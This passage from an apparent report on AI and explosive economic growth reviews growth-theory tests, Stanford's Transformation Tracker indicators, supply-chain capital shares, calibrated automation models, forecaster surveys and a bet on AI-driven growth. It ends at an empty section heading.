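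One of Nordhaus's tests is whether capital outgrows output, but the result depends on how statisticians count capital. If they count one computer as two when its speed doubles, capital does outgrow output in the simplified model. If they count what the equipment cost, output outgrows capital, because each dollar of equipment produces more every year. Very fast growth also needs capital that pays for itself quickly. An economy that saves 21 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year has capital worth three years of output when it grows by 2 percent a year, but only 0.6 years of output when it grows by 30 percent. The slow fall in capital relative to output, which Nordhaus counted against a singularity, is therefore weak evidence either way.

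The prediction about information capital has a similar weakness. Fast growth might need mostly steel, concrete and machine tools, in which case the information share of capital could stay modest throughout a boom.

The projected dates have the same weakness as Davidson's trend, because Nordhaus's data end before AI systems could do much office work or programming. The data are good evidence that no acceleration had begun by then, but much weaker evidence about how likely one is to begin in 2035.

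### Twelve indicators from Stanford

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a successor to these tests, the Takeoff Tracker, on 10 June 2026 and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The team is Erik Brynjolfsson, Connacher Murphy and Philip Trammell. Trammell also co-wrote the review of growth theory cited throughout this report.

The Stanford tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's predictions: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It omits the elasticity of substitution, σ, because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also omits the ratio of capital to output, because its direction is ambiguous, and unmeasured productivity gains, because nobody regularly publishes estimates of them.

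The Stanford Digital Economy Lab may later add the last of these. It already surveys how much people would have to be paid to give up generative AI, which measures a benefit that GDP largely misses. According to the lab, the total benefit grew between July 2025 and March 2026 mainly because each user valued generative AI more, but the value per user fell slightly from March to July.

The tracker replaces the three dropped tests with overall growth, output per hour, the real interest rate, energy use, electricity generation, and two measures of how much of a product's whole supply chain is automated. It includes the interest rate because people who expect to be much richer want a higher return before they will save. Counting its several measures of information capital, the tracker has twelve indicators.

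### How the lab grades an indicator

The lab compares each series with what chance alone might have produced, in five steps:

1. It converts shares to a scale without upper or lower limits, using the logarithm of the share divided by the remainder. Growth rates need no conversion.
2. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The fitted model allows for the fact that a series above its trend in one period tends to stay above it for a while.
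3. It simulates many artificial histories from this model and refits the model to each, because the trend itself is uncertain.
4. It simulates what could have happened after 2019, with the trend held flat at its 2010 level.
5. It compares the latest one-year average with those simulations.

A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

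The fourth step matters most for the capital share. Suppose that a share stood at 40 percent in 2010 and kept rising by a quarter of a point a year, reaching 44 percent in 2026. The simulations stay around 40 percent. If only one in twenty of them exceeds 43 percent, the lab records strong evidence, even though the share has only continued its earlier trend. If the simulations had followed that trend too, 44 percent would have been their average and the result would have been neutral.

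The lab made this choice deliberately. It wants a lasting trend to count as evidence because a transformation could already be slowly under way, and it wants a series that had been falling to recover to its 2010 level before it counts at all. Both aims are reasonable, but "strong evidence" then means only that the share is well above its 2010 level, not that it has risen faster since AI arrived.

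These are the readings from 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral |
| Growth of output per hour | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Supply-chain capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Supply-chain capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
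| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Growth of energy use | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

The first release of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, in June 2026, rated seven series neutral, three mild and two strong. Only the interest rate's rating, which was neutral in June, has changed since then. The overall verdict was "no decisive evidence" in both June and July.

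If nothing had changed since 2010, about a fifth of the 12 series, or 2.4, should reach mild or strong evidence by chance, but six do. If the series were independent, the probability of at least six doing so by chance would be about 2 percent. They are not independent, because one boom in software and data centres can raise several of them together. The six results support the conclusion that American companies now own more computers and software than before. Information equipment has only returned to the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s, and explosive growth did not follow then.

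A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) uses a separate set of indicators and reaches much the same conclusion. It finds that financial markets respond strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation. So far AI has affected growth mostly through investment.

### Following a dollar down the supply chain

The tracker's most original indicators are the two supply-chain measures, which the lab calls network-adjusted private capital shares. They measure how much of a dollar spent on a product goes to capital, including capital used by its suppliers and their suppliers.

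Suppose that a factory assembles computers without any workers. Of every $100 in sales, the owner keeps $20 and pays $80 for parts:

| Stage | Wages | Capital | Paid to the next supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | $0 | $20 | $80 |
| Parts | $35 | $25 | $20 |
| Materials | $12 | $8 | $0 |
| Total | $47 | $53 | |

Capital receives 100 percent of the value added in assembly, but only 53 percent of the price of a computer. The assembly factory would look fully automated in ordinary industry statistics, but making twice as many computers would still require about twice as many workers at the parts and materials companies.

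In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Imas and Trammell put the actual capital share for American computers and electronics at around 50 percent and describe it as very stable. The Stanford tracker shows it as flat or slightly falling. The highest capital share in any sector is also flat, and lower than it was earlier this century.

If capital's share of the chain's income reached 100 percent, no one in the chain would receive a wage. Machines would dig the ore, refine the silicon, make the chips and build the equipment that does all this. If such a chain also produces the machines it runs on, it can copy itself, and its growth no longer depends on the number of workers. Automating final assembly isn't enough to reach 100 percent if any other step still needs people. Higher profits alone could also raise the share, though not to 100 percent, so a rise to 60 percent would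 need checking against markups.

Imas and Trammell expect this to happen for at least some goods, and they consider it a new kind of shift. But it could raise or lower the national capital share. Suppose 90 percent of spending goes to products whose supply chains machines could run, with a supply-chain capital share of 45 percent. The other 10 percent goes to work people want from other people, such as live performance, with a capital share of zero. The national share is then 40.5 percent. If machines take over those chains completely, the share rises to 90 percent if spending patterns stay the same, but falls to 30 percent if people soon have all the machine-made goods they want and spend 70 percent of their money on human services.

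Trammell thinks the rise is more likely, because richer societies invent new things to buy. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in 1400 who foresees automation and predicts that people will soon have enough horses and yurts and will spend the rest of their income on singers. Singers' share of spending stayed negligible because later generations could buy cars, medicines and telephones. A recent example from the interview is Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are much better, because people keep finding uses for computing power.

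### How fast a self-copying economy could grow

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay, estimates what would happen at the far end of this scale, with every supply chain in the economy at 100 percent. It combines American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. It then uses these data to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything, a quantity named after the mathematician John von Neumann.

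Workers are not free in this calculation, because robots and computers must replace them. A robot body costs $30,000 in the central case. Working around the clock at $30 an hour, it would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Technology doesn't improve beyond what automation itself requires. Converted from the essay's continuous rates to yearly growth, and with each row adding a complication to the one above, the results are:

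| Assumptions | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 84% | 134% |
| Robots and computing cost money | 75% | 120% |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 67% | 101% |
| Delivery takes 1 month and construction causes 6 months' delay | 57% | 80% |
| People consume part of the output | 26% | 38% |

The economy doubles in about a year without consumption and in two to three years with it. The slower pace is close to the 30 percent annual growth that Davidson counts as explosive. If robots and computing are ten times as expensive, and none of the later complications are included, the doubling time at today's hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

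Energy is a more serious limit. Building enough capital for the economy to grow fourfold would use up most of the world's oil. Switching to solar power with batteries would reduce the day-and-night growth rate by more than 40 percent, before accounting for delays and consumption.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 5 to 20 percent of output and machinery from 1 to 17 percent, while data centres would take only half a percent. Nordhaus's information-capital test could therefore fail even during explosive growth. Growth also could not reach these rates at once, because the mix of industries would have to change first, which the essay expects to take several years.

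According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with the essay's author, the estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. The essay argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. This argument is mostly right about physical capacity, but it leaves out what people choose to buy. If the output of machine-made goods doubled every year but those goods made up only 30 percent of spending, measured output would grow by about 30 percent a year rather than 100.

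None of this shows when explosive growth might begin. The calculation describes an economy in which supply-chain capital shares are 100 percent, and the share for electronics is about half that and isn't rising. The calculation still makes these shares worth watching, because the effects could be large if one of them reached 100 percent.

### Does the capital share lead or trail?

Only two series give strong evidence: capital's share, and software and research as a share of business assets. The grading method explains much of this. Both shares move slowly and have long-standing upward trends that help carry them above their 2010 levels, while growth rates have no such trend.

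Shares also vary less from year to year than growth rates do. In the simplified version of Nordhaus's model, capital's share rises from 20 to 24.5 percent in about ten years, while growth rises from 2.4 to 3 percent. The rise in the share would be easy to notice, but recessions and recoveries could easily hide the rise in growth. So the share can give an earlier warning even in a model where the two rise together from the start. But higher markups would also raise the share by four or five points while growth seems flat.

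In most models of automated production that Trammell and Korinek review, the capital share and growth move together. But in Aghion and colleagues' model of essential tasks, a high capital share only confirms a boom that has already begun.

AI's early effects on jobs suggest that the national capital share could lag. The Stanford lab tracks 4.6 million workers through payroll records. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Other researchers think remote work explains some of this gap.

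Even if AI caused the entire employment gap, it would barely change the national accounts. Workers of that age hold 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample, and the most exposed occupations account for 38 percent. If young people are spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the most exposed occupations make up about 2.8 percent of workers. A gap of 5.8 points a year then amounts to 0.16 percent of all jobs. If all the lost pay went to capital, capital's share would rise by less than a tenth of a point a year, a small fraction of its recent rise.

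*Explosive growth from substitution* describes how production during the Industrial Revolution moved away from land, which people could not expand, and towards what the new technology needed. Labour is the input that people cannot expand today, but the essay notes that its share has not declined much so far in the 2020s and that it has far more varied uses than farmland had. The economy could keep depending on people in the AI supply chain, or in work such as health care, where demand grows quickly as incomes rise.

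The capital share in the electronics supply chain should give fewer false alarms than the national capital share. If machines were about to copy themselves without human help, wages would have to disappear from the supply chain that makes computers, whatever happened to spending on singers or doctors. But it could miss an acceleration that came from automated research while factories still needed workers.

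## Calibrated models of AI and growth

Indicators can show that the economy has changed, but not how much automation it would take for growth to accelerate. To estimate that, economists calibrate a model by choosing its parameters to match past data, then calculate what happens as AI spreads. Three calibrated models from 2026 give answers that seem to conflict. Anton Korinek co-wrote two of them and Charles Jones co-wrote two, so the differences come from the assumptions rather than from rival schools of economists.

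### Thirteen percent of human work

The lowest threshold comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Its model divides research into sectors that help one another. AI workers run on chips, so better chips and better software both enlarge the AI workforce. A larger workforce does more research of every kind and produces more goods, and some of the extra output pays for more chips. Growth accelerates without limit if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of research.

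*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for other economists, puts the threshold at 13 percent if AI automates the same fraction of tasks in every sector. This is a fraction of the tasks that people do now, in both research and production, so it excludes work that machines already did before AI.

A simplified version of the model shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose that the number of people is constant and that AI workers take over a fraction f of human tasks in every activity. If the AI workforce then grows by 1 percent, the labour available to each activity grows by f percent. The table gives the long-run effect of 1 percent more labour in each activity:

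| Activity | Eventual increase in the AI workforce |
|---|---|
| Chip research | 5.0% |
| AI software research | 1.2% |
| Producing goods and services | 1.0% |
| All other research | 0.6% |
| Total | 7.8% |

The AI workforce sustains its own acceleration if 7.8 × f is greater than 1, so f must exceed 13 percent. The value for chips comes from the φ of about 0.8 found for chip research, and the value for other research comes from Davidson's φ of −2. The value for software, 1.2, is the number that makes the total match the published threshold, though it is close to the estimates of AI software returns described earlier.

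Chip research dominates the total because each doubling of chip density has needed only slightly more researchers than the last. With these values, automating a task in chip research raises growth five times as much as automating one in goods production, and nine times as much as automating one in other research. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the advantage over goods production is about ten times, which is closer to the ratio given here for other research.

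Growth also rises steeply before the threshold. In their model, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate. In the simplified version, long-run growth is twice as fast at 7 percent, four times as fast at 10 percent, and nearly thirteen times as fast at 12 percent. As in Davidson's 2021 model, the economy would approach these rates slowly, so they would not appear in growth statistics in the year that AI reached 10 percent of tasks.

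### How 13 percent fits with 75 percent

The 13 percent threshold is a share of the work now done by labor, while the 75 percent threshold is capital's share of all income. If capital receives 40 percent of income today and AI automates 13 percent of the work that earns the other 60 percent, capital's share in a Cobb-Douglas economy rises by about 8 points, to 48 percent, which is still far below 75 percent.

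The rest of the gap comes from chips and software. Davidson's 2021 model has one kind of technology, which improves with difficulty, and machines don't get better any faster than everything else. In the newer model, the AI workforce grows through better chips and software even if nobody spends more on it. Weakening those two sources raises the threshold:

| Returns to chip research | Returns to software research | Human tasks AI must automate | Capital's share in goods at the threshold |
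|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 13% | 48% |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 19% | 51% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 27% | 56% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 36% | 62% |
| 0 | 0 | 64% | 79% |

Without either source, explosive growth requires AI to do 64 percent of human tasks. Capital's exponents are then 0.79 in goods (α) and 0.64 in research (β), which puts them on the same boundary, 3α + β = 3, as Davidson's 75 percent. The two models therefore have the same condition for the ordinary economy, but the newer one adds two sectors where research has been much more productive.

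How much to trust the 13 percent threshold therefore depends mostly on how productive chip research will be, which nobody knows. The 5 in the table is based on the past half century of packing more transistors onto a chip. If chip research became only half as productive, the threshold would rise only to 19 percent. The result would be much less striking if chip research became as hard as research in general.

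A bigger weakness is the Cobb-Douglas assumption, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. It rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. Such bottlenecks would make each addition to the AI workforce less useful than the last. Growth can still explode in their model if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this, but then the speed of automation also matters, and automating 13 percent is no longer enough. Since most estimates put σ below 1, 13 percent is better read as a lower limit than as a forecast.

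Just above the threshold, output could still take many decades to become infinite. In the fast case, where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, this happens within six years. That simulation leaves out bottlenecks. In the simplified version, full automation of software research contributes 1.2 to the total and the 5 percent elsewhere adds 0.3, so the total would remain above 1 even if software returns were only 0.7.

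The capital-share test could miss this case. Automating 5 percent of human work outside software would raise capital's share from 40 to about 43 percent, and ordinary changes in profit margins have moved the share by more than that.

### Machines that improve faster than people

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the opposite assumption, that every task is essential. They set σ between tasks at 0.3, so output is limited by the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links. Before making projections, they use the model to work out how automation contributed to past growth.

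In their account, a firm gives a task to a machine at the moment when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch itself saves nothing, because the two cost the same at that point. The gain comes in later years, as the machine keeps improving and the worker improves very little. This leads to a simple formula for the growth of total factor productivity:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share × (growth of machines' productivity − growth of workers' productivity)

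Productivity here means how much a machine or a worker achieves at a given task. The baseline covers workers getting better at their tasks and anything else that affects the whole economy, such as better management.

In American private business since 1950, labour has become 2.3 percent more effective each year, judging by output per hour and labour's share. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which let people concentrate on fewer tasks. At σ = 0.3, this raised labour's effectiveness by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points a year, so the baseline is about −0.1. Total factor productivity still grew by 1.2 percent a year. Capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than workers. Across the industries studied, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in farming to 9.5 in computers and electronics.

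The 1.7 percent is the weakest input because no official series records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti instead had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated, decade by decade. If the pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the gap for private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points, but the late March version gave at least 3. Jones and Tonetti warn in that version that the numbers may change again.

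Still, the exercise shows most clearly so far why capital's share is hard to interpret. By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while capital's share rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Automation raised the share, but cheaper machine work lowered it almost as much. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero and at least 87 percent of productivity growth would not have happened.

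The same thing has happened to computers. Their owners' share of business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, although computing power increased enormously.

### A slow acceleration at a constant capital share

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve workers. Better machines lead firms to automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They use the familiar φ of −2 and run the model with two settings for how quickly machines improve:

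| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Infinite output | Not in the main case | Shortly before 2060 |
| Capital's share in the main case | 36–37% | 36–37% |

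Under the private-business setting, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. Under the computer setting, growth accelerates dramatically but still takes about 40 years to become explosive.

Tasks hold growth back when people improve at them slowly and machines remain bad at them or expensive to use. Jones and Tonetti's examples include sitting with a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate deal. Jones's example from research is that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

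If 5 percent of tasks stayed human forever, even infinitely productive machines in the other 95 percent would eventually multiply output only about 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, assumed to be 0.5 percent a year. In the main case, no task stays human forever, but the last ones are automated only gradually. Under the private-business setting, the two cases are almost the same for the next 75 years.

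One of their illustrations probably overstates how much weak links limit output. If machines became infinitely productive at half of the work people are now paid for, roughly all office work, output would rise by just under a fifth. But this calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the former office workers contribute nothing. If they moved into nursing or construction, output would rise further.

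The capital-share test does badly here. In the main case the share stays near 36 percent while growth rises. With a constant share, and once the other influences they measure have faded,

growth per person = 0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate

where the automation rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. A rate of 1.7 percent gives growth of 2.9 percent, and a rate of 7 percent gives 10.5 percent, with the same capital share in both economies. Capital's share does climb to 100 percent if machines eventually do everything, but under the private-business setting growth stays on the same path as in the main case for decades first.

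Their condition for an explosion resembles Davidson's, though the threshold is much lower. A 1 percent increase in ideas eventually raises overall productivity by about 1.8 percent, so η is 1.8 instead of 1. Research spending grows in step with output, which has the same effect as setting β to 1. With α at 0.36,

ηβ/(1−α) = 1.8/0.64 = 2.8

which is just short of the 3 that φ = −2 requires. The loop gain is 0.95 under the private-business setting and 2.06 under the computer setting. With a gain of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent a year, growth per person eventually settles at 19 percent a year, though the economy needs centuries to get there.

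A long-run capital share of 38 percent instead of 36 would push the private-business case past the threshold for explosive growth. The national accounts can't measure capital's exponent to within two percentage points, so we can't use them to determine which side of the threshold the economy is on.

Neither setting is a good forecast on its own. The private-business setting projects AI's effects from the record of tractors, machine tools and office computers. The computer setting starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are already too early unless growth catches up. Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes and expect something in between. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, reports a newer fast scenario in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor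 argues that growth will reach at least 30 percent by then because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

### Fifteen percent growth by 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written at the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model how different amounts of AI would affect the American economy by 2030. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. It can help a worker with a task or replace the worker. People who lose their jobs have to look for new ones, mostly in other occupations. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

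All three scenarios begin with the same estimates for mid-2026. AI could do 14 percent of human work, weighted by wages, and people use it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all human work. From there the scenarios diverge:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
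| Fraction of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Human work automated | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| Growth of output | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital's share | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

These scenarios have no probabilities attached. The extreme one assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the model, adds that this scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. Some of the economists who reviewed the scenario thought it was closer to a thought experiment.

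In the extreme scenario, workers end up with almost exactly the same total income as they would without AI, because their share of income falls by a quarter while output rises by a third. Wages in cognitive jobs, however, end up 11.5 percent below the path without AI, while wages elsewhere end up 34 percent above it.

Capital's share rises less than one might expect from so much automation. In the paper's formulas, workers receive 60 percent of income before AI, and machines take over 27 percent of their work. That alone would move 16 points of income to capital, raising its share from 40 to 56 percent. But the automated work becomes less than half as expensive, and with σ at 0.5, people don't buy enough extra of it to make up for the lower price. Spending on it falls from 16 to 11 percent of income, which would put capital's share at 51 percent. The sudden demand for machines then makes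 capital scarce and raises its return from 6.5 to 8.3 percent a year, which brings the share back up to 55 percent.

Because of that last step, a higher capital share can accompany lower growth. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how easily the economy can add capital. If it can add capital without limit at an unchanged return, output in 2030 is 43 percent above the path without AI and capital's share is 51 percent. If capital arrives very slowly, output is only 21 percent above that path, but capital's share is 59 percent. Anyone using the share to judge how close the economy is to explosive growth would rank the two cases in the wrong order.

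### A burst instead of a loop

The extreme scenario's growth of 15 percent at a capital share of 55 percent is consistent with the 75 percent threshold, because the threshold concerns growth that feeds on itself. With α at 0.55 and φ at −2, growth in this scenario could not accelerate without limit even if machines did all research. The 15 percent growth comes from moving 27 percent of human work to better and cheaper machines within a few years, and from building the capital to do it.

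If AI stopped spreading and improving in 2030, output would stay at its higher level, but growth would fall back to not much more than 2 percent once investment and employment had adjusted. The burst of growth could instead continue for some years after 2030, because AI would by then be doing only 30 percent of human work, and in this model it could eventually do 62 percent. At the same pace, AI would soon take over the rest of that 62 percent. Growth would then depend on further improvements in AI, on robots, which the model leaves out, or on research.

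Research contributes almost nothing by 2030. In the model, the share of output spent on research follows a preset path, so when AI makes output a third higher, research spending is a third higher too. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI, and even in the long run, a research budget a third larger would raise it by only about 10 percent.

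But Korinek and colleagues largely build this result into the model. They assume a rate of AI improvement in each scenario, and faster research can't change it. They say that the model therefore cannot produce an explosion and that its research effects are probably a lower bound. At least two reviewers told them they might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The omission matters most in the extreme scenario, because it automates 27 percent of human work, about twice the 13 percent at which growth explodes in the model of Davidson and colleagues. The comparison is rough, since their threshold assumes equal automation in every sector and the extreme scenario leaves manual work untouched. But automation matters most in chip and software research, which consist mainly of cognitive work. If AI did over a quarter of that work and bottlenecks were mild, the burst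 of growth could turn into a feedback loop before AI ran out of tasks to automate. If bottlenecks were as strong as Jones and Tonetti assume, the burst would fade, but the capital share would be near 55 percent in either case.

### What an observer would notice

In the extreme scenario, growth gives the clearer early signal. Growth depends on how fast AI is spreading, while capital's share depends on how much work AI has taken over so far. The paper's formulas imply growth of about 7 percent over 2027, compared with the dot-com peak of 4.7 percent in 1999, if we ignore the time people spend looking for new jobs. Capital's share at the end of 2027 would be about 44 percent, only 4 points higher than before AI. Higher markups could explain a rise of that size, but not growth of 7 percent.

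Soon afterwards, the speed at which capital's share rises would become informative. The share rises by almost 15 points between 2026 and 2030, compared with 5 points in 20 years on Davidson's trend. In the substantial scenario, it rises by 4 points in four years, while growth more than doubles to 5.4 percent. The American headline series has moved almost as fast since 2019, with hardly any contribution from AI.

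A forecaster waiting for a share of 75 percent would miss fast growth in all three models, unless machines eventually took over every task:

| Model | What AI or other machines must automate | What happens to growth | Capital's share an observer would see first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, equal automation | 13% of human tasks in every sector | Long-run rate doubles at 8%; accelerates without limit above 13% | About 48% at the threshold |
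| Davidson and colleagues, fast case | All software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere | Output becomes infinite within six years | About 43% as it begins |
| Jones and Tonetti, private-business setting | Nearly all tasks, including the hardest | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 36–37%, with no trend |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer setting | Nearly all tasks, but much sooner | 9.6% a year by 2040 | 36–37%, with no trend |
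| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 27% of human work by 2030 | About 7% in 2027 and 15.4% by 2030 | About 44% at the end of 2027, then 55% by 2030 |

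## What forecasters, economists and bond markets expect

Capital's share changes only once machines take over work or their owners earn more. Expectations can change years earlier, because people form them from news about AI. Surveys record some of these expectations, and long-term bond prices may reveal others.

### A survey of economists and AI specialists

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* questioned 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records, and 401 members of the American public. They described three ways AI might develop by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days. In the rapid one, it runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory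 work faster than people. The first two growth effects in the table come from Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*

| AI progress by 2030 | Economists' probability | Effect on American growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | Almost none |
| Moderate | 47% | 0.1 to 0.2 points a year |
| Rapid | 14% | Growth of 3.5% a year |

When the question specified no scenario, the median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent annual growth. Government and private forecasters usually expect 1.7 to 2.0 percent, according to the abstract of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

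In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the fraction of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. AI would cause about half of the fall by 2050, or 10 million lost jobs. When no scenario is specified, the forecast for 2050 is 58 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no forecast of labour's share of income. The employment forecasts can't substitute for one, because labour's share doesn't have to fall when fewer people work. The closest question was about wealth. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast is that the richest tenth of Americans will own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, up from 75 percent in 2030.

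Korinek and colleagues came closer to asking about the capital share. They asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, and how often it will replace workers, then put the median answers into their model. The result was close to their "substantial" scenario, in which output in 2030 is 8 percent higher than without AI and capital's share is 44 percent. That implies growth of roughly 4 percent a year, whereas the other survey asked the public about growth directly and got 2.5 percent. The surveys differ in timing and wording, but people may expect more from AI than their growth forecasts reflect.

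The economists attributed their caution to slow adoption, tasks that still need people, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some also expected ageing populations and wars to offset part of the gain. These are good reasons to expect little extra growth by 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050, when the robots of the rapid scenario would have been available for 20 years. The economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 under that scenario is still only 1 to 7 percent.

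Large banks expect US growth to slow from 2.6 percent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). The chief US economist at Goldman Sachs does not expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028.

### The case against growth above 10 percent

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

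They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then converting the answer into a growth rate:

| Yearly growth | Income after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,620 times |

Growth would also have to start from its present rate. If it stayed at 2 percent for five more years, it would then have to be 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double incomes within 15 years. Moll and Imas's baseline, that doubling incomes in 15 years would already be a huge change, seems to come from this exercise. The exercise is a useful check on careless talk about growth rates, but nobody has reliable intuitions about incomes in 2041 either.

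Their main argument is about what an explosion requires. They agree that a textbook growth model can produce one once AI replaces workers. But they argue that the result depends on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines make.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
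4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology also grows explosively.

The second assumption fails if there are bottlenecks, such as jobs too messy to automate, certain services people want from other people, or scarce physical materials. Spending then shifts towards whatever machines can't supply, as in Baumol's cost disease.

The third may fail because capital accumulates slowly. The economy in the earlier example, with capital worth three years of output, invests 21 percent of its output to grow by 2 percent a year. To grow by 10 percent with the same ratio of capital to output, it would have to invest 45 percent, so people would consume much less at first. It could avoid this only if new machines paid for themselves much faster than today's capital does. Firms also need customers before they will invest. The writer Martin Ford, quoted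 in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, argues that mass production must eventually decline under full automation, because the workers who lose their incomes are also the buyers.

Moll and Imas are right that several things could prevent explosive growth, but they overstate how many conditions must hold at once. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from faster research, so a burst of growth doesn't need the fifth assumption. Automation doesn't have to reach the whole economy either, since machines take over only 27 percent of human work in that scenario. A burst of growth does need very fast adoption and rapid investment, and Moll and Imas's case is strongest on those two points.

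Moll has also bet on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless American output per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year before the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump would not settle the bet. MacAskill's side would break even on average if such growth had a 20 percent chance, so they need not think it more likely than not. They may need a probability above 20 percent, though, since a dollar would matter less to them in a world that had suddenly become rich.

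### The case for 10 percent or more

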